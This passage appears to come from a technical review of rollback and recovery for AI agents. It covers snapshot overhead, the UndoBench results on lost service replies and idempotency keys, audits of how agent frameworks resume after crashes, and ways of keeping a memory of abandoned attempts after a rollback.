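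The Mario result is probably weak evidence about office work. A player who dies in a platform game can lose all progress, so returning to a point just before the mistake is unusually valuable, whereas an agent that enters a wrong amount can often correct it. Some of the gain also came from something other than rollback, since taking snapshots raised the score even when the agent could not use them. According to the paper, snapshots can affect the timing of the games.

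They measured overhead by replaying recorded tool calls, with a snapshot after each call and a rollback to an earlier state.

| Tasks | Added time with PLANARIAN | Added time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 PostgreSQL tasks, including remote rollback | 3% | Not tested |

The overhead is low partly because PLANARIAN takes most snapshots while the agent waits for the model. In the PostgreSQL tasks, the proxy's extra SQL made each database request take 1.3 times as long, but this added less than 0.3% to the total time. These replays show that frequent statepoints add little overhead, but not whether an agent completes more administration tasks when it can roll back.

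### UndoBench and lost replies

Most agent benchmarks don't measure recovery. According to *Always-On Agents*, AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents recover when a service makes a change but its reply never arrives. Each trial runs the same workflow twice, once normally and once with a lost reply. **Conditional recovery** is the share of trials in which the agent recovers from the lost reply, counting only trials whose normal run succeeded. This separates an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task.

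The main test covered 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending an alert, and used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, or 83.5%. They recovered in 1,124 of those 2,406 trials, or 46.7%.

| Method | Conditional recovery | Trials with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retries with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
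| Retries with a local log of calls | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The last column counts all trials, including those where the normal run failed. The advantage of idempotency keys isn't statistically significant, because there were only 12 workflows and the effect varied greatly between them. Only three of the services recognised the keys, and agents always recovered without duplicates when using those three.

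In a later test, Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise the keys. With two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, conditional recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and no trial had a duplicate. With plain retries, the same models had recovered in 21.5% of trials, so a more capable model doesn't seem to make up for a service that can't recognise repeats.

UndoBench's exactly-once rate, which counts successful trials with no duplicated or missing effects, first came out at 0% for every method because the software had failed to save the number of completed changes. Sah and colleagues recalculated it from the original logs, without rerunning the agents, and got 46.7%. This matches conditional recovery because the benchmark already required a recovered run to have no duplicated or missing effects, so the corrected figure isn't independent support for the main result.

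The right response also depends on when the fault occurs. With the larger models, plain retries recovered in 78.4% of trials when the fault came before the service had changed anything. When a fault interrupted a change with several parts, retries never worked, with or without keys. Checking the service's state before retrying worked in 26% of those trials, and all of the successes were in one of the four workflows tested.

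UndoBench left out checkpoint restoration because it couldn't take snapshots of the remote services. It calculates idempotency keys from each call's arguments, so the keys work when the arguments stay the same. A restored agent may write different arguments, and the 97.2% is probably too optimistic for that case.

### What frameworks mean by "resume"

Developers often rely on an agent framework to save progress and resume after a crash or a pause for approval. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares what five frameworks promise with what they do. The main tests used scripted steps instead of a language model and counted effects in a log outside the framework.

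| Framework | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoint feature | Doesn't rerun completed work | Reran a completed step |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Doesn't rerun steps that succeeded | Reran none after a pause for approval, but reran completed work after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting for an event | Reruns the code before the wait, which developers must make safe to repeat | As documented |
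| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Resumes from a saved file | Refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

The fifth framework, AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, leaves the developer to store the saved state. Restoring the same state twice caused no repeated effects.

CrewAI's error is especially easy to miss. In Khan's test, a counter correctly ended at 11 even though one step had run twice. CrewAI had rebuilt the counter from its starting value, so the repetition appeared only in the outside log. If that step had issued a $40 refund, the customer would have received $80 while CrewAI's own records looked correct. A developer who tests a framework's resume feature should therefore count refunds at a simulated payment provider instead of relying on the framework's saved state.

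Khan proposes a contract with six rules that a framework should satisfy:

- Execution continues from the last saved progress.
- Each effect happens at most once on a branch.
- A new branch uses the answer that the caller supplied for it.
- The framework rejects invalid state instead of saving it.
- Each approval works only once.
- Two recoveries from identical saved state make the same decisions.

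Khan used a formal model to check that the rules are compatible, but this check doesn't show that any product follows them. No two of the five frameworks behaved the same way across the tests. The tested versions date from July 2026, and later releases may differ.

The third and fifth rules can conflict. Suppose a manager's "yes" to the refund reaches the framework twice. The second message could be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a request to run the step again on a new branch. Khan proves that if the two messages are identical, no framework can always respond correctly. The caller needs a way to mark a request as a retry or a new branch.

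When Khan answered "yes" and then "no" at the same saved approval, LangGraph used "yes" both times. When 16 processes sent the same approval at once, LangGraph ran the approved action 16 times instead of once in each of ten repetitions. Khan has written an add-on that lets only one process claim an approval, and it prevented duplicate runs in tests with two processes.

### Remembering the abandoned attempt

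If a rollback also erases the model's memory of the failed attempt, the agent may make the same mistake again. If the memory stays, the agent may look for a file that no longer exists or treat an invoice as corrected when the rollback has undone the correction. PLANARIAN's notice is a simple remedy, but it leaves outdated statements in the text the model reads.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the earlier context together with the project's files, then adds a summary that the agent wrote before the rollback. The summary might list ideas that failed and alternatives to try. AgentRewind uses its log to supply the results of tool calls made before the checkpoint, so it doesn't repeat those calls.

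AgentRewind completed more of 82 engineering tasks than either continuing from the damaged state or starting again with notes from earlier attempts. Agents had notes both with AgentRewind and when starting again, so the second comparison mostly shows the benefit of keeping good work from before the mistake, rather than the value of the notes.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is more selective about what the model remembers. It keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of past attempts and the reason the last one failed. It leaves out any description of the current state, which must come from the restored checkpoint. The agent must recheck any observation that depended on an undone action. Across three benchmarks, the system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

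If a system restores everything, the abandoned attempt survives only as a record, but in the billing task some of the attempt's effects remain. Suppose the operator has restored the sandbox and the invoices to their state just after step 2, but the refund is still in effect.

| Memory from the abandoned attempt | Status after the rollback | What to tell the model |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 17 is now $400 | It is $440 again | The rollback undid this change |
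| An update without a condition changed every invoice | Still a useful lesson | Keep it |
| Invoice 19 is unpaid | Staff may have changed it since | Check it again |
| The customer received a $40 refund for invoice 17 | Still true | Keep it, with the provider's refund number |

If the notice reads only "the environment has been restored", the agent could conclude that the refund was undone too and issue it again. The harness should get the list of surviving effects from the provider or its own log rather than from the agent's summary, which may leave one out. The model may ignore even a complete list, so the provider still needs an idempotency key that stays the same after a rollback.
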